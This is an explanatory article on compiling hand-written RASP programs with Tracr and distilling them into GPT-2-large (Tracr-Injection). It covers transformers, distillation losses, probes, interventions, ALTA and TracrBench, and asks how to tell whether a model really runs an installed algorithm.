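# Distilling a hand-written algorithm into a pretrained language model, and testing whether the model runs it

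## What does it mean for a language model to run a given algorithm?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. People design its architecture, but they do not specify how it should add numbers or match brackets. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights to improve the predictions, and whatever procedure the network ends up with for addition is a by-product. A small line of research instead starts from an algorithm that a person has written out in full and tries to make an existing language model carry it out, step by step, in its layers. Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) attempted this in *Tracr-Injection* with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, using three algorithms that check whether brackets balance, count how often a letter occurs, and add two numbers, respectively.

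Getting the right answers from the model is fairly easy, but showing that it reaches them by the intended steps is much harder.

### Transformers, training and distillation

GPT-2 is a transformer, as are most current language models. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. From then on the network keeps one vector at each token position, and every layer reads from that vector and adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Two kinds of component do the adding. As Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe them, attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron") process information within each position. An attention layer contains several attention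 heads working side by side, each with its own learned rule for which positions to read and what to copy from them. If $x$ is the residual stream on entering a layer, then

$$x' = x + \sum_{h} h(x), \qquad x'' = x' + m(x'),$$

where the sum runs over the attention heads $h$ and $m$ is the MLP. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every candidate next token.

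Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so an intermediate result from an early layer stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Such a result often corresponds to a direction in the stream, meaning a particular weighted combination of the vector's numbers. Researchers can therefore ask where in a network a quantity such as a carry digit is stored, and whether later layers use it.

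A model gets its general abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. Hinton and colleagues had the student match the teacher's output probabilities in 2015. FitNets, a method from the same year, also had it match the teacher's hidden activations, through a small learned map between the two networks' vectors; *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) describes that map as scaffolding that developers discard after training. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for machine translation, writes the combined objective as

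$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{F}\big(f_{\text{teacher}}(x),\, f_{\text{student}}(x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}$ is the ordinary loss on correct answers, $f$ stands for a network's internal state on input $x$, $\mathcal{L}_F$ measures how far apart the two states are (by squared error or cosine similarity, for instance), and $\alpha$ sets the balance.

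Most work on distillation uses hidden states to improve the student's outputs. The gain can be modest. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as teacher, *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) reports that students that matched both hidden states and outputs did 2–3% better than students that matched outputs alone. When the goal is to install an algorithm, hidden states matter for a different reason, since a student that has to match only the answers may compute them by any method.

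### The same sums by different routes

Take two networks that both learned addition from every pair of numbers between 0 and 99. One has stored a table with 10,000 entries. Given 36 + 59, it finds the entry for that pair and outputs 95. The other network works through the columns from the right. Write $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the digits in column $i$ and $c_i$ for the carry coming into it, with $c_0 = 0$. The network computes

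$$s_i = a_i + b_i + c_i, \qquad \text{digit}_i = s_i \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \lfloor s_i / 10 \rfloor.$$

For 36 + 59, the carrying network adds 6 + 9 = 15 in the units column, writes 5 and carries 1. It then adds 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 in the tens column, so the answer is again 95. The two networks agree on all 10,000 sums, so no test inside that range can distinguish them. For 236 + 159, the carrying network repeats its steps, gets 15, then 9, then 3, and outputs 395. The table has no entry for 236, so the network that uses it could output anything.

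The two networks behave the same on the training range but use different mechanisms. Below, "the program" means the hand-written symbolic algorithm that the designer wants the model to run, which in this example is the column procedure. A program variable is an intermediate quantity that the program computes, here the carries $c_i$ and the column sums $s_i$. A shortcut is a computation that gives the program's answers on the training inputs without following its steps. The table counts as a shortcut only because the designer wanted the model to carry.

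Models that learned arithmetic from text tend to fit neither description. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the same sum, 36 + 59, and finds two parallel paths in Claude. One estimates the answer's rough size and the other determines its last digit. When asked how it got the result, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1, so a model's own account of its arithmetic is poor evidence about the mechanism. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined Llama3-8B and three other models and found what it calls a "bag of heuristics", in which single neurons respond to loose numerical patterns. One neuron fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, which slightly favours 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, and many such small contributions together select the right token. *Language Models Use Trigonometry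 to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that the models add by combining these helices, much as one adds angles on a clock face.

A shortcut can also come very close to the program. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) argue in *The Lookahead Limitation* that language models handle carries by looking only one digit ahead. A model writes the leading digit first, so it needs to predict whether a carry will arrive from the right. The next column is usually enough to tell, because a sum of 10 or more produces a carry and a sum of 8 or less cannot. It is not enough when the sum is exactly 9. In 147 + 255, for example, the tens column gives 4 + 5 = 9, so the answer's first digit depends on the units. One digit pair in ten sums to 9, so the rule mostly works with two numbers. With three or more numbers, the carries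 become more complicated and the rule fails.

*Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) measures the contrast between using a table and carrying. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on sums of up to 12 digits by training a small set of added weights. It scored 91.5% on those lengths, 13.0% on sums of 13 to 20 digits and 0.0% on sums of 21 to 30. An AI coding agent also wrote addition circuits directly into the same model's weights, and these answered every test sum correctly up to 30 digits. But the agent reported that the circuits can fail when five to eight neighbouring columns each sum to 9, which almost never happens in random test sums. Perfect scores on sums much longer than those used in fine-tuning therefore don't guarantee that a network matches the textbook procedure.

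### Three standards of evidence

The weakest standard is that the model gives the same answers as the program. Testing for this is better for ruling out an algorithm than for confirming one. A counting program ignores what it counts, so its accuracy should be the same for any kind of item. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) reports that frontier models' accuracy at counting list items varies by more than 40% with the kind of item, even when list length and formatting are identical. This rules out a plain counting program in those models. If accuracy had been constant, several mechanisms could still have explained it.

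A stricter standard requires the program's variables to be readable inside the model. Researchers test this with a probe. They fit a simple function from the residual stream to a variable's known value, then check its predictions on new inputs. They usually keep the function linear because a flexible enough probe could do the computation itself. In 36 + 59, for example, it could calculate the carry from the digits even if the model had only retained the digits.

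Even when a linear probe can read a value from a model's activations, the model may not use that value. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) found that several open models linearly encoded a list's true length on questions they answered wrongly, more clearly in the Qwen and Gemma families than in Llama and OLMo. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) recovered a running count at every depth they probed in six open models, and in early layers the rounded value matched the true count between 69% and 96% of the time. When they overwrote that count at the final token, just before the answer, the answer stayed the same almost everywhere.

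The most demanding standard is that the model should respond to a changed variable as the program would. Researchers test this with an intervention, which means overwriting part of the network's internal state during a run to see how the output changes. In the earlier example, 36 + 59, the column procedure outputs 85 if the carry into the tens column is forced to 0. Suppose a probe has found a direction in the network that encodes the carry, and a researcher sets it to the value it takes when there is no carry. If the network outputs 85, it reads the carry from that direction and uses it as the program does. If it still outputs 95, the direction may be an unused copy, or the network may also hold the carry in a second place. An output of 61 would suggest that the edit broke something. Many edits cause errors, so a wrong answer is weak evidence unless it is the specific one the program would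 give. In an interchange intervention, the researcher takes the replacement state from the same network's run on a different input.

Lindsey and colleagues give an example from ordinary language, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". When they suppressed the model's internal features for Texas and activated those for California, the output became "Sacramento", as expected if the model first maps the city to its state and then the state to its capital. They also report that the same model uses shortcut reasoning alongside this two-step route, so a mechanism can affect the output without fully determining it.

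A failed intervention at one site also does not settle whether a model runs the algorithm. When Dai and Fan shifted the count at every item position from the middle layers onward, and not just at the final token, the answer changed in three of the six models. It changed by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of shift, whereas the answer of a program that reports its counter would change by 1. The other three models' answers did not change.

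### Why install a known algorithm?

Vergara-Browne and Soto start from a gap between what transformers can express and what they learn. RASP is a small programming language whose instructions correspond to transformer operations, and Tracr compiles RASP code into weights. Together they can be used to build a working transformer for a task such as bracket matching, but pretraining on text seldom produces one. Before any extra training, GPT-2 scored 0.0% on the paper's bracket and counting tasks and 0.1% on addition. Guessing yes or no on the bracket task would score about 50%, because half the generated strings balance. The zero therefore suggests that GPT-2 was not answering in the expected form at all, which makes it weaker evidence about GPT-2's ability to match brackets than it seems.

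Seven years after GPT-2, language models without tools have still not closed the gap. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) asked frontier models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long. Every model without code execution became less accurate as the numbers grew, mostly because it misaligned the two numbers or mishandled a carry where a column summed to 9 or 10. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 judged an unbalanced string of 11 brackets to be balanced. Dai and Fan tested 205 models, some from 2026, on counting identical items in a row. Every model whose limit they could determine lost the exact count, at a median of 50 items and at most 627. Claude Fable 5 reached about 317. Switching on step-by-step reasoning did not change the median.

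So the observation holds, but it is no longer much of a practical reason to install these particular algorithms. Gemini 2.5 Pro added long numbers far more reliably once it could run code. The tasks given to GPT-2 are also small, with at most 40 letters to count and sums that stay within three digits. Many current models can count 40 identical items unaided. GPT-2 had to count one letter among others, which is harder, and the six open models that Dai and Fan tested on such mixed sequences were right only 10% to 48% of the time. But plain fine-tuning on the answers took GPT-2 to 99.7% or better on all three tasks, which weakens the argument from accuracy the most. Harder tasks may leave more room for improvement. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) fine-tuned two models of 3 and 4 billion parameters on 12,800 arithmetic examples, and they scored only 42.2% and 61.7% on six-digit problems.

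The stronger reasons for installing an algorithm are about knowing how the model works. A fine-tuned GPT-2 answers bracket questions well, but nobody can say in advance which internal quantities it relies on. If the model runs an installed program, its developers know what the variables are and could read off the number of open brackets at each position as the model runs.

Interpretability researchers could also use such a model to check their tools against a known answer, which they largely lack now. Methods for automated circuit discovery search a network for the small set of components responsible for a task. Without a known answer, researchers have to score the result indirectly. Nikankin and colleagues, for example, kept the components they had identified in Llama3-8B, replaced the rest with average values, and found that the circuit retained 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic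 prompts. This shows that the circuit is sufficient on those prompts, but not that the researchers have described its workings correctly. With a known program inside the model, they could check their description against it, provided the model really runs the program. If the model has learned a shortcut instead, a tool that correctly reports the shortcut will fail the check.

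## How is a hand-written program turned into a teacher network?

Distillation needs a teacher that is certain to run the intended program. If the teacher were trained on examples, nobody would know which procedure it had learned. Vergara-Browne and Soto instead write the algorithm in RASP and use Tracr to compile it into the weights of a transformer. A transformer whose weights come from a program rather than from training is called a compiled model.

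### The operations of RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed RASP so that a program can move information only in ways that a transformer can. Every value in a RASP program is either a sequence with one entry per token position or a square table with one entry per pair of positions. A program starts with the sequence `tokens`, which holds the input, and the sequence `indices`, which numbers the positions from 0. For the input "[(])", `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3. A transformer has the same information before its first layer, since the residual stream at each position begins as the sum of a token vector and a position vector.

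An element-wise map applies the same function to each position separately. Adding 1 to `indices` gives 1, 2, 3, 4, and comparing `tokens` with "(" gives false, true, false, false. In the transformer, MLP layers compute these maps.

Moving information between positions takes two operations, select and aggregate, which together describe an attention head. Select takes a sequence of keys $k$, a sequence of queries $q$ and a yes-or-no condition $p$, and fills in a table:

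$$S_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p(k_j, q_i) \text{ holds} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Row $i$ marks the positions that position $i$ reads, so the table corresponds to the head's attention pattern. The condition can depend only on the values at those two positions, because attention also scores positions in pairs. Aggregate then averages some sequence of values $v$ over the selected positions:

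$$y_i = \frac{\sum_j S_{ij} v_j}{\sum_j S_{ij}}.$$

If every position selects itself and everything before it, the values 10, 20, 30 become 10, 15, 20.

The remaining operation, which RASP calls `selector_width`, counts the selected positions, $w_i = \sum_j S_{ij}$. An attention head cannot count directly, because its weights always add up to 1 however many positions it reads. The usual solution puts a marker at the beginning of every input. The head attends equally to the marker and the $w$ selected positions, so the marker receives a weight of $x = 1/(1+w)$. The head copies only that weight into the residual stream, and the next MLP recovers the count as $w = 1/x - 1$. With three selected positions, the marker gets a weight of 1/4 and the MLP returns 3. Without the marker, Weiss and colleagues need a second head to compute the count.

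### A bracket checker, token by token

Shuffle-Dyck is the set of strings in which every type of bracket balances, whatever the order between types. The string "[(])" belongs to it, although the square and round brackets cross. Vergara-Browne and Soto's program covers round, square and curly brackets. They compile it for causal attention, in which each position reads only itself and earlier positions, because GPT-2 works that way. All the counts are therefore running totals. For square brackets, the program amounts to four lines:

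```
opened    = count(select(tokens == "["))
closed    = count(select(tokens == "]"))
diff      = opened - closed
negatives = count(select(diff < 0))
```

The difference is the number of square brackets still open. The negative counter gives the number of positions so far at which closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. On "[(])" the program variables take these values:

| Token | "[" opened | "]" closed | Square difference | Square negatives | "(" opened | ")" closed | Round difference | Round negatives |
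|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ( | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ] | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The curly-bracket variables stay at 0 throughout. Further element-wise maps combine the three types into two flags, one for any nonzero difference and one for any nonzero negative counter. The string balances up to a given position if both flags are 0 there. On "[(])" this first happens at the last bracket. A final map outputs the result at the position where the model has to answer and "false" everywhere else.

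The string ")(" needs the negative counter:

| Token | "(" opened | ")" closed | Round difference | Round negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| ( | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The string ")(" has one bracket of each kind, so the final difference is 0. But the difference was −1 at the first token, and the negative counter is a running total, so the counter is still 1 at the end and the program rejects the string. A model that compared only the final totals would accept it. That shortcut fails only on strings like this one, where the totals match but a bracket closes too early.

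At each position, the Shuffle-Dyck program in *Thinking Like Transformers* computes the fraction of tokens so far that are opening brackets minus the fraction that are closing brackets. The program library that DeepMind (2022) published with Tracr gives the example "a()b(c))", for which this balance is 0, 1/2, 0, 0, 1/5, 1/6, 0, −1/8. The last value is negative because the string has one closing bracket too many. The fraction version for two bracket types needs only two layers and three heads, but it copies the balance at the last position to all earlier positions, which causal attention does not allow. Vergara-Browne and Soto's version avoids this by answering at the end. Its variables are whole numbers, such as the number of brackets still open, which are easier to read out of a network than fractions.

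### Calculating the weights

Weiss and colleagues worked out how many heads and layers a program needs, but left the weights to training. They trained transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks, using only the answers, and the best networks reached at least 99.5% accuracy on seven of them. Some had clearly learned something other than the program. The network that reversed its input handled sequence length differently from the RASP code: one of its heads favoured the last position, whereas the program reads all positions equally. For sorting, even networks with one layer fewer than the program requires averaged 99.0% accuracy. They apparently took advantage of the small alphabet and counted how often each symbol occurred, which is enough to write out the sorted list. On three of the harder tasks, Weiss and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty for differences between their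 attention patterns and the program's selectors. These networks exceeded 99% accuracy, and their attention patterns were similar to the selectors. This was an early method related to distilling a program's internal states.

Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles a program into a network without training. It first traces the program into a graph with one node for each operation, then works out every value that each node can take. It needs these values because, by default, it gives each program variable its own block of dimensions in the residual stream, with one dimension for each possible value. The dimension for the current value holds a 1 and the others hold 0 (one-hot encoding). If the programmer marks a variable as numerical, Tracr instead stores its value in a single dimension. Averages such as the bracket fractions need this numerical encoding.

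The list of possible values is finite only if the inputs are limited, so the user has to fix the vocabulary and the maximum length before compiling. An example in DeepMind's instructions compiles a program that reverses a list, for the symbols 1, 2 and 3 and a maximum length of 5. With that length limit, a bracket count could range from 0 to 5 and would take 6 dimensions, while the difference between two counts could range from −5 to 5 and would take 11. The encoding can't represent a longer input or one with a new kind of bracket.

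Tracr next translates each node separately. An element-wise map on one-hot variables becomes an MLP that works as a lookup table. When the map has two inputs, as the bracket difference does, the table needs an entry for every pair of values. That is 36 entries at a maximum length of 5. At 90 tokens, the limit Vergara-Browne and Soto give for their bracket program, the table would need 91 × 91 = 8,281 entries for each bracket type. Many of these entries would be for pairs that can never occur together.

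A select becomes the part of an attention head that scores positions, and an aggregate becomes the part that copies values. Selected positions get a score of 1 and unselected ones 0. The marker at the beginning gets an extra score $\beta$, and Tracr multiplies everything by 100 before the softmax, the function that turns scores into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(100\,(S_{ij} + \beta\, b_j)\big)}{\sum_{j'} \exp\big(100\,(S_{ij'} + \beta\, b_{j'})\big)},$$

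where $b_j$ is 1 for the marker and 0 elsewhere. The large factor makes the softmax behave almost like a yes-or-no choice. With $\beta = \tfrac12$, the selected positions share nearly all the weight, and the marker takes it only if nothing else qualifies. With $\beta = 1$, the marker always shares equally with the selected positions, which is what counting requires.

Because of this construction, Tracr generally does not let a programmer join two selectors with "or", as RASP does. If a head adds the scores for two conditions, a position that meets both gets 2 and a position that meets one gets 1. After multiplication by 100, the softmax gives almost no weight to the position with the lower score, although "or" should select both. Lindner and colleagues prove that no single head can fix this except in special cases. A programmer can get round it by first building a variable that holds pairs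 of values, but this takes many more dimensions. Despite the restriction, Lindner and colleagues wrote compatible versions of all the tasks in *Thinking Like Transformers*.

Tracr then assigns the blocks to alternating attention and MLP layers. It chooses a layer for each node based on the longest chain of operations leading to it, so that every variable is computed before another operation reads it. In the bracket program, the heads that count brackets can work in parallel, but the negative counters need a later attention layer because they depend on the differences. The layout is correct but sometimes uses more layers than necessary, and an unused layer adds zero. Finally, Tracr joins all the blocks of dimensions into one residual stream and writes out the weight matrices. For the bracket program, the stream holds 30 labelled variables. Nine of these are the raw attention outputs from counting,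 six for the bracket totals and three for the negative counters.

### Does a compressed model keep the program?

Reserving separate dimensions for every variable in every layer wastes space. Trained networks seem to pack more features into the residual stream than it has dimensions by storing them along overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Lindner and colleagues tested whether they could squeeze a compiled model in a similar way. They froze its weights and trained one matrix $W$, which every layer uses to translate between the original stream of $D$ dimensions and a smaller one of $d$. The training loss had two parts:

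$$\mathcal{L}(W) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{loss}\big(f(x), \hat f_W(x)\big) + \sum_i \big(h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x)\big)^2\Big].$$

The first loss term compares the final outputs of the compiled model $f$ and the compressed model $\hat f_W$. The second compares what the two models compute at each layer $i$, which penalises the compressed model for reaching the answer through different intermediate states.

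Their first program gives, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". On "xacx" it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiled model has 14 dimensions, and the compressed model did about as well with 6. With 8 dimensions, the compressed model mostly kept separate dimensions for the variables that matter to the answer. It dropped the dimensions for the letters a, b and c, which the program never needs to tell apart, and stored the position numbers along overlapping directions. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method, did not separate the useful variables from the useless ones in this way.

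The second program sorts a list. For each token, it counts how many tokens are no larger, which gives the token's target position, and a second attention layer moves the token there. The compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the compiled model's stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean they point in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the gap to the target position, which the compiled model stores as a one-hot vector and the compressed model seems to store as a single number.

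The compressed sorter did not fully keep the original computation. It probably still works out a target position and then moves the token, but the compiler's labels no longer show where that position is stored or how to read it. Cosine similarity alone is not enough to determine whether a network has re-encoded a variable or changed the algorithm. The result is still a warning for distillation, because the model learned a different encoding even though the loss explicitly rewarded matching states and training changed only one matrix. If every weight can change, as in a pretrained student, the model can depart from its teacher in far more ways.

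### How compiled models differ from trained ones

A compiled model is much tidier than a trained one. Most of its weights are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions, so a researcher who knows the labels can read a count directly from the activations. Its attention patterns are nearly all-or-nothing. It also gives one definite output, whereas a language model assigns a probability to every token and has many components that only slightly change those probabilities.

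Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation, a step in which GPT-2 and most later models rescale the vector at each position before a layer processes it. This rescaling would make the stored size of a numerical variable depend on everything else in the vector. Layer normalisation also complicates translation from a trained network back to a program. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates trained GPT-2-style transformers into a RASP-like language, but the translation preserves their behaviour exactly only if layer normalisation acts linearly. Sah notes that many newer architectures also lack the MLP biases and absolute position vectors that Tracr relies on.

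These differences matter less when a compiled model serves as a teacher than when researchers use it to test interpretability tools. The student only has to hold the same variables somewhere in its residual stream, not copy the teacher's weights, and clearly separated variables make a clear target. An interpretability tool, however, may succeed on a compiled model only because each variable has its own dimensions, so Lindner and colleagues treat success on compiled models as a minimum requirement. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) translates its compiled models into transformers whose weights are distributed like those of trained ones.

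### ALTA: loops and smaller tables

A RASP program cannot loop for as long as the input requires, because each step occupies a particular layer. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) removed this limit with a new language and compiler. The compiler turns a program into a transformer whose layers all have the same weights, so each layer runs one iteration of the loop. The program can include a stopping condition.

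Shaw and colleagues' example program checks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Each position starts with its own bit as its parity, and only the first position counts as finished. On each pass, a position whose left neighbour has finished combines that neighbour's parity with its own bit and becomes finished. For 1, 0, 1, the second position becomes 1 on the first pass and the third becomes 0 on the second, so the number of 1s is even. A string of $N$ bits takes $N-1$ passes. They also wrote an addition program that needs $N+2$ layers for numbers of up to $N$ digits, and the compiled version answered every sampled sum of 1 to 50 digits correctly.

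ALTA also replaces Tracr's lookup tables with lists of rules, each of which uses only the variables it needs. For example, one rule in the parity program sets a position's parity to 1 if the position is unfinished, its own bit is 0, and its left neighbour is finished with parity 1. The MLP then needs about one hidden unit for each rule, whereas Tracr needs one for each combination of values. To check whether a string of $N$ letters, from an alphabet of $K$, is one of $V$ known words, a full table needs $K^N$ entries, but $V$ rules are enough. The reduction in size is largest in ALTA's program for SCAN, a benchmark that turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than $10^{60}$ possible combinations of values, but the compiled MLPs need fewer than 2,000 hidden dimensions.

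The SCAN program can take up to 512 layers, however, which limits its use as a teacher. GPT-2 has a fixed number of layers, each with different weights, so distilling a loop into it would require a separate layer for every pass. ALTA also omits layer normalisation and has little support for numerical calculation. Shaw and colleagues trained networks to imitate the steps of ALTA programs, with mixed results on unfamiliar inputs, but they did not use pretrained language models.

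### A stock of ready-made programs

Writing RASP takes practice because even simple tasks need a very different approach from ordinary programming. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 RASP programs and their compiled weights. Most use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, the longest uses 43, and the largest compiled model has 2.7 million parameters. A version of GPT-4 wrote 49 of the programs correctly, and the researchers wrote the rest by hand. On a test set of 101 tasks, GPT-4-turbo, the best model at the time, solved 57 in RASP with five attempts at each, compared with 96% in Python. These 2024 results are weak evidence of what current models could do.

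To check each teacher, they first ran its RASP program on 1,000 inputs and compared the outputs with those of an ordinary Python function. They then ran Tracr's validator on the program, compiled it, and tested the resulting transformer on the same 1,000 inputs. Testing the transformer is necessary because Tracr does not compile every correct program into an equivalent transformer, and a student trained on a faulty one would learn the fault.

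Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend TracrBench for testing interpretability tools but not for developing them, because compiled weights have many more zeros and a much simpler structure than trained ones. They argue that a tool that can interpret trained transformers should also work on compiled ones, so failure on TracrBench would be evidence against the tool. Lindner and colleagues are less sure, because a tool might depend on some feature that only trained networks have.

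Compiled models can also isolate a problem that distillation faces, which is that two models can produce the same outputs in different ways. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses Tracr to compile two programs that detect the letter pair "ab" differently. The compiled models agree at all 98 positions in a test set of all 30 strings of a's and b's up to four letters long. Because their weights come from known programs, researchers can check whether a test of mechanism distinguishes them.

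## How is the program distilled into GPT-2 without damaging its language ability?

Once Tracr has produced a teacher, Tracr-Injection trains GPT-2-large, which has 36 layers and about 770 million weights, to imitate it. The training has to change the model enough to install a new procedure, but not so much that it stops predicting ordinary text as it did before. Vergara-Browne and Soto use one loss for the task's answers, one for the internal states and one for ordinary text, and add them up:

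$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{ALG} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{KL}, \qquad \alpha = \beta = \gamma = 1.$$

The compiled model's weights stay fixed. Training changes only GPT-2 and a linear map that translates its residual stream into the compiled model's.

### What each loss rewards

$\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that GPT-2 gives to the correct tokens. It covers only the answer, so in "211 + 123 = 334" it trains GPT-2 to predict the digits of 334 but not the question.

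$\mathcal{L}_{ALG}$, the algorithm loss, compares the two networks' internal states layer by layer. Let $h^i$ be GPT-2's residual stream after layer $i$ at some token position, $c^i$ the compiled model's residual stream at the same place, $W$ the linear map and $k$ the number of layers in the compiled model. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{ALG} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\Big(1 - \cos\big(W h^i,\, c^i\big)\Big),$$

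where $i = 0$ is the stream before the first layer. The cosine depends only on the vectors' directions, not on their lengths. Only GPT-2's first $k$ layers have a counterpart in the compiled model, so the later layers are free to turn the stored result into an answer.

The map runs from GPT-2 to the compiled model, which is important for preserving GPT-2's language ability. GPT-2-large's residual stream has 1,280 numbers at each position, while the compiled bracket checker's has roughly 600. The program variables therefore take up only part of GPT-2's stream, called the program subspace, and the other directions stay free for language. If the map ran the other way, GPT-2's whole residual stream would have to match a vector that contains only bracket counts.

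Cosine similarity can be high even when GPT-2 gets an important variable wrong. Suppose a compiled vector holds 30 one-hot variables, and GPT-2 reproduces it perfectly except for putting the 1 in the wrong place for one variable. The cosine is then 29/30 and the loss in that layer is only about 0.03, even if that variable determines the answer. Many variables also keep the same value at most positions, such as the curly-bracket counts in a string without curly brackets, and GPT-2 can match those with a constant. Vergara-Browne and Soto do not report how close the cosines were to 1 at the end of training.

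$\mathcal{L}_{KL}$ protects the model's existing abilities. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the original GPT-2 gives token $t$ the probability $p(t)$ and the model in training gives it $q(t)$, the divergence is

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}.$$

Suppose the original model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the new one gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.4) \approx 0.09$. It is the same whichever word comes next, because the target is the original model's prediction. Swapping the two models' probabilities in the formula gives the reverse divergence, and the paper does not specify which version it uses. The text comes from FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages. The loss is zero at the start of training and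 increases only as GPT-2's predictions drift from the original model's.

### Swapping everything outside the program subspace

GPT-2 could match the teacher's states perfectly without using them. It could write the bracket counts into the program subspace to satisfy $\mathcal{L}_{ALG}$, but still compute its answer from other directions. Vergara-Browne and Soto try to prevent this by interfering with the residual stream during training, right after layer $k$, the last layer that $\mathcal{L}_{ALG}$ covers.

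They first split GPT-2's vector $h$ into two parts. One part, $h_{proj}$, is the projection onto the program subspace, meaning the directions that the map $W$ reads. If no row of $W$ is redundant, $h_{proj} = W^\top (W W^\top)^{-1} W h$. The remainder, $h - h_{proj}$, has no effect on $Wh$. They keep the first part and replace the remainder with that of another example in the same batch:

$$h' = \mathrm{roll}(h - h_{proj}) + h_{proj}.$$

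The function "roll" shifts the remainders along the batch by some number of places, and those that fall off one end return at the other.

Two dimensions and a batch of two examples are enough to see the effect. Let the first axis be the program subspace, and let the two vectors be (3, 4) and (1, 2). Their projections are (3, 0) and (1, 0), and their remainders are (0, 4) and (0, 2). Exchanging the remainders gives

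$$(3,4) \to (3,2), \qquad (1,2) \to (1,4).$$

Suppose the first coordinate holds the program's result and the second holds a guess from some shortcut. A later layer that reads the first coordinate still gets the right information, but one that reads the second gets the guess for a different question. That guess would be right only about half the time on the bracket task, where half the strings balance, and almost never on addition. A model that depends on the second coordinate therefore has a high $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$, and training pushes it towards using the first.

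Borrowing the remainder from another example removes the shortcut's guess. Setting the remainder to zero would too, but the later layers would then receive vectors unlike any in pretraining, whereas a borrowed remainder looks normal and is only wrong for this question. Vergara-Browne and Soto also stop gradients from passing through the borrowed remainder, so GPT-2 does not learn to adjust one example's remainder to suit another's answer.

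The swap still leaves GPT-2 some ways to avoid using the program. The compiled model's residual stream contains the input tokens as well as the counts, so the program subspace includes a copy of every bracket. Layers after $k$ could in principle read those brackets from earlier positions and compute the answer without using the counts. The subspace is also large, since a map with roughly 600 outputs can read almost half of GPT-2-large's 1,280 dimensions. It can therefore carry other information, though this makes the cosine somewhat worse.

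A more basic gap is that neither the algorithm loss nor the swap requires GPT-2 to compute one variable from another. The bracket program computes the negative counter from the running difference. GPT-2 could instead compute each one directly from the brackets and write it into its proper layer, and $\mathcal{L}_{ALG}$ would be just as low.

### The training data

Each task is a short line of text that ends with the answer. For Shuffle-Dyck, the prompt is a question about whether the parentheses are correctly matched, followed by a string such as "[]{(})", and the model has to answer yes or no. The strings are random, with up to 30 brackets. The compiled model doesn't use the words of the question.

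The counting prompt asks how many times "x" occurs in a sequence like "x y x x y", for which the answer is 3. Each sequence has up to 40 letters, all x or y. If no training example repeats, as the paper says, sequences of 14 letters or fewer can make up at most about 3% of the examples, because there are only 32,766 of them. If x and y are equally likely at each position, a 40-letter sequence has between 14 and 26 x's about 96% of the time, so the training data would contain very few extreme counts.

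The addition data consists of sums of two numbers, each at most 450, to keep answers within the compiled model's three-digit limit. A full run in the paper uses 960,000 task examples, but there are only about 203,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 450, so either the sums repeated four or five times on average or the addition run was shorter than the others. The paper's description also does not rule out that the training set contained 123 + 211 while the test set contained 211 + 123.

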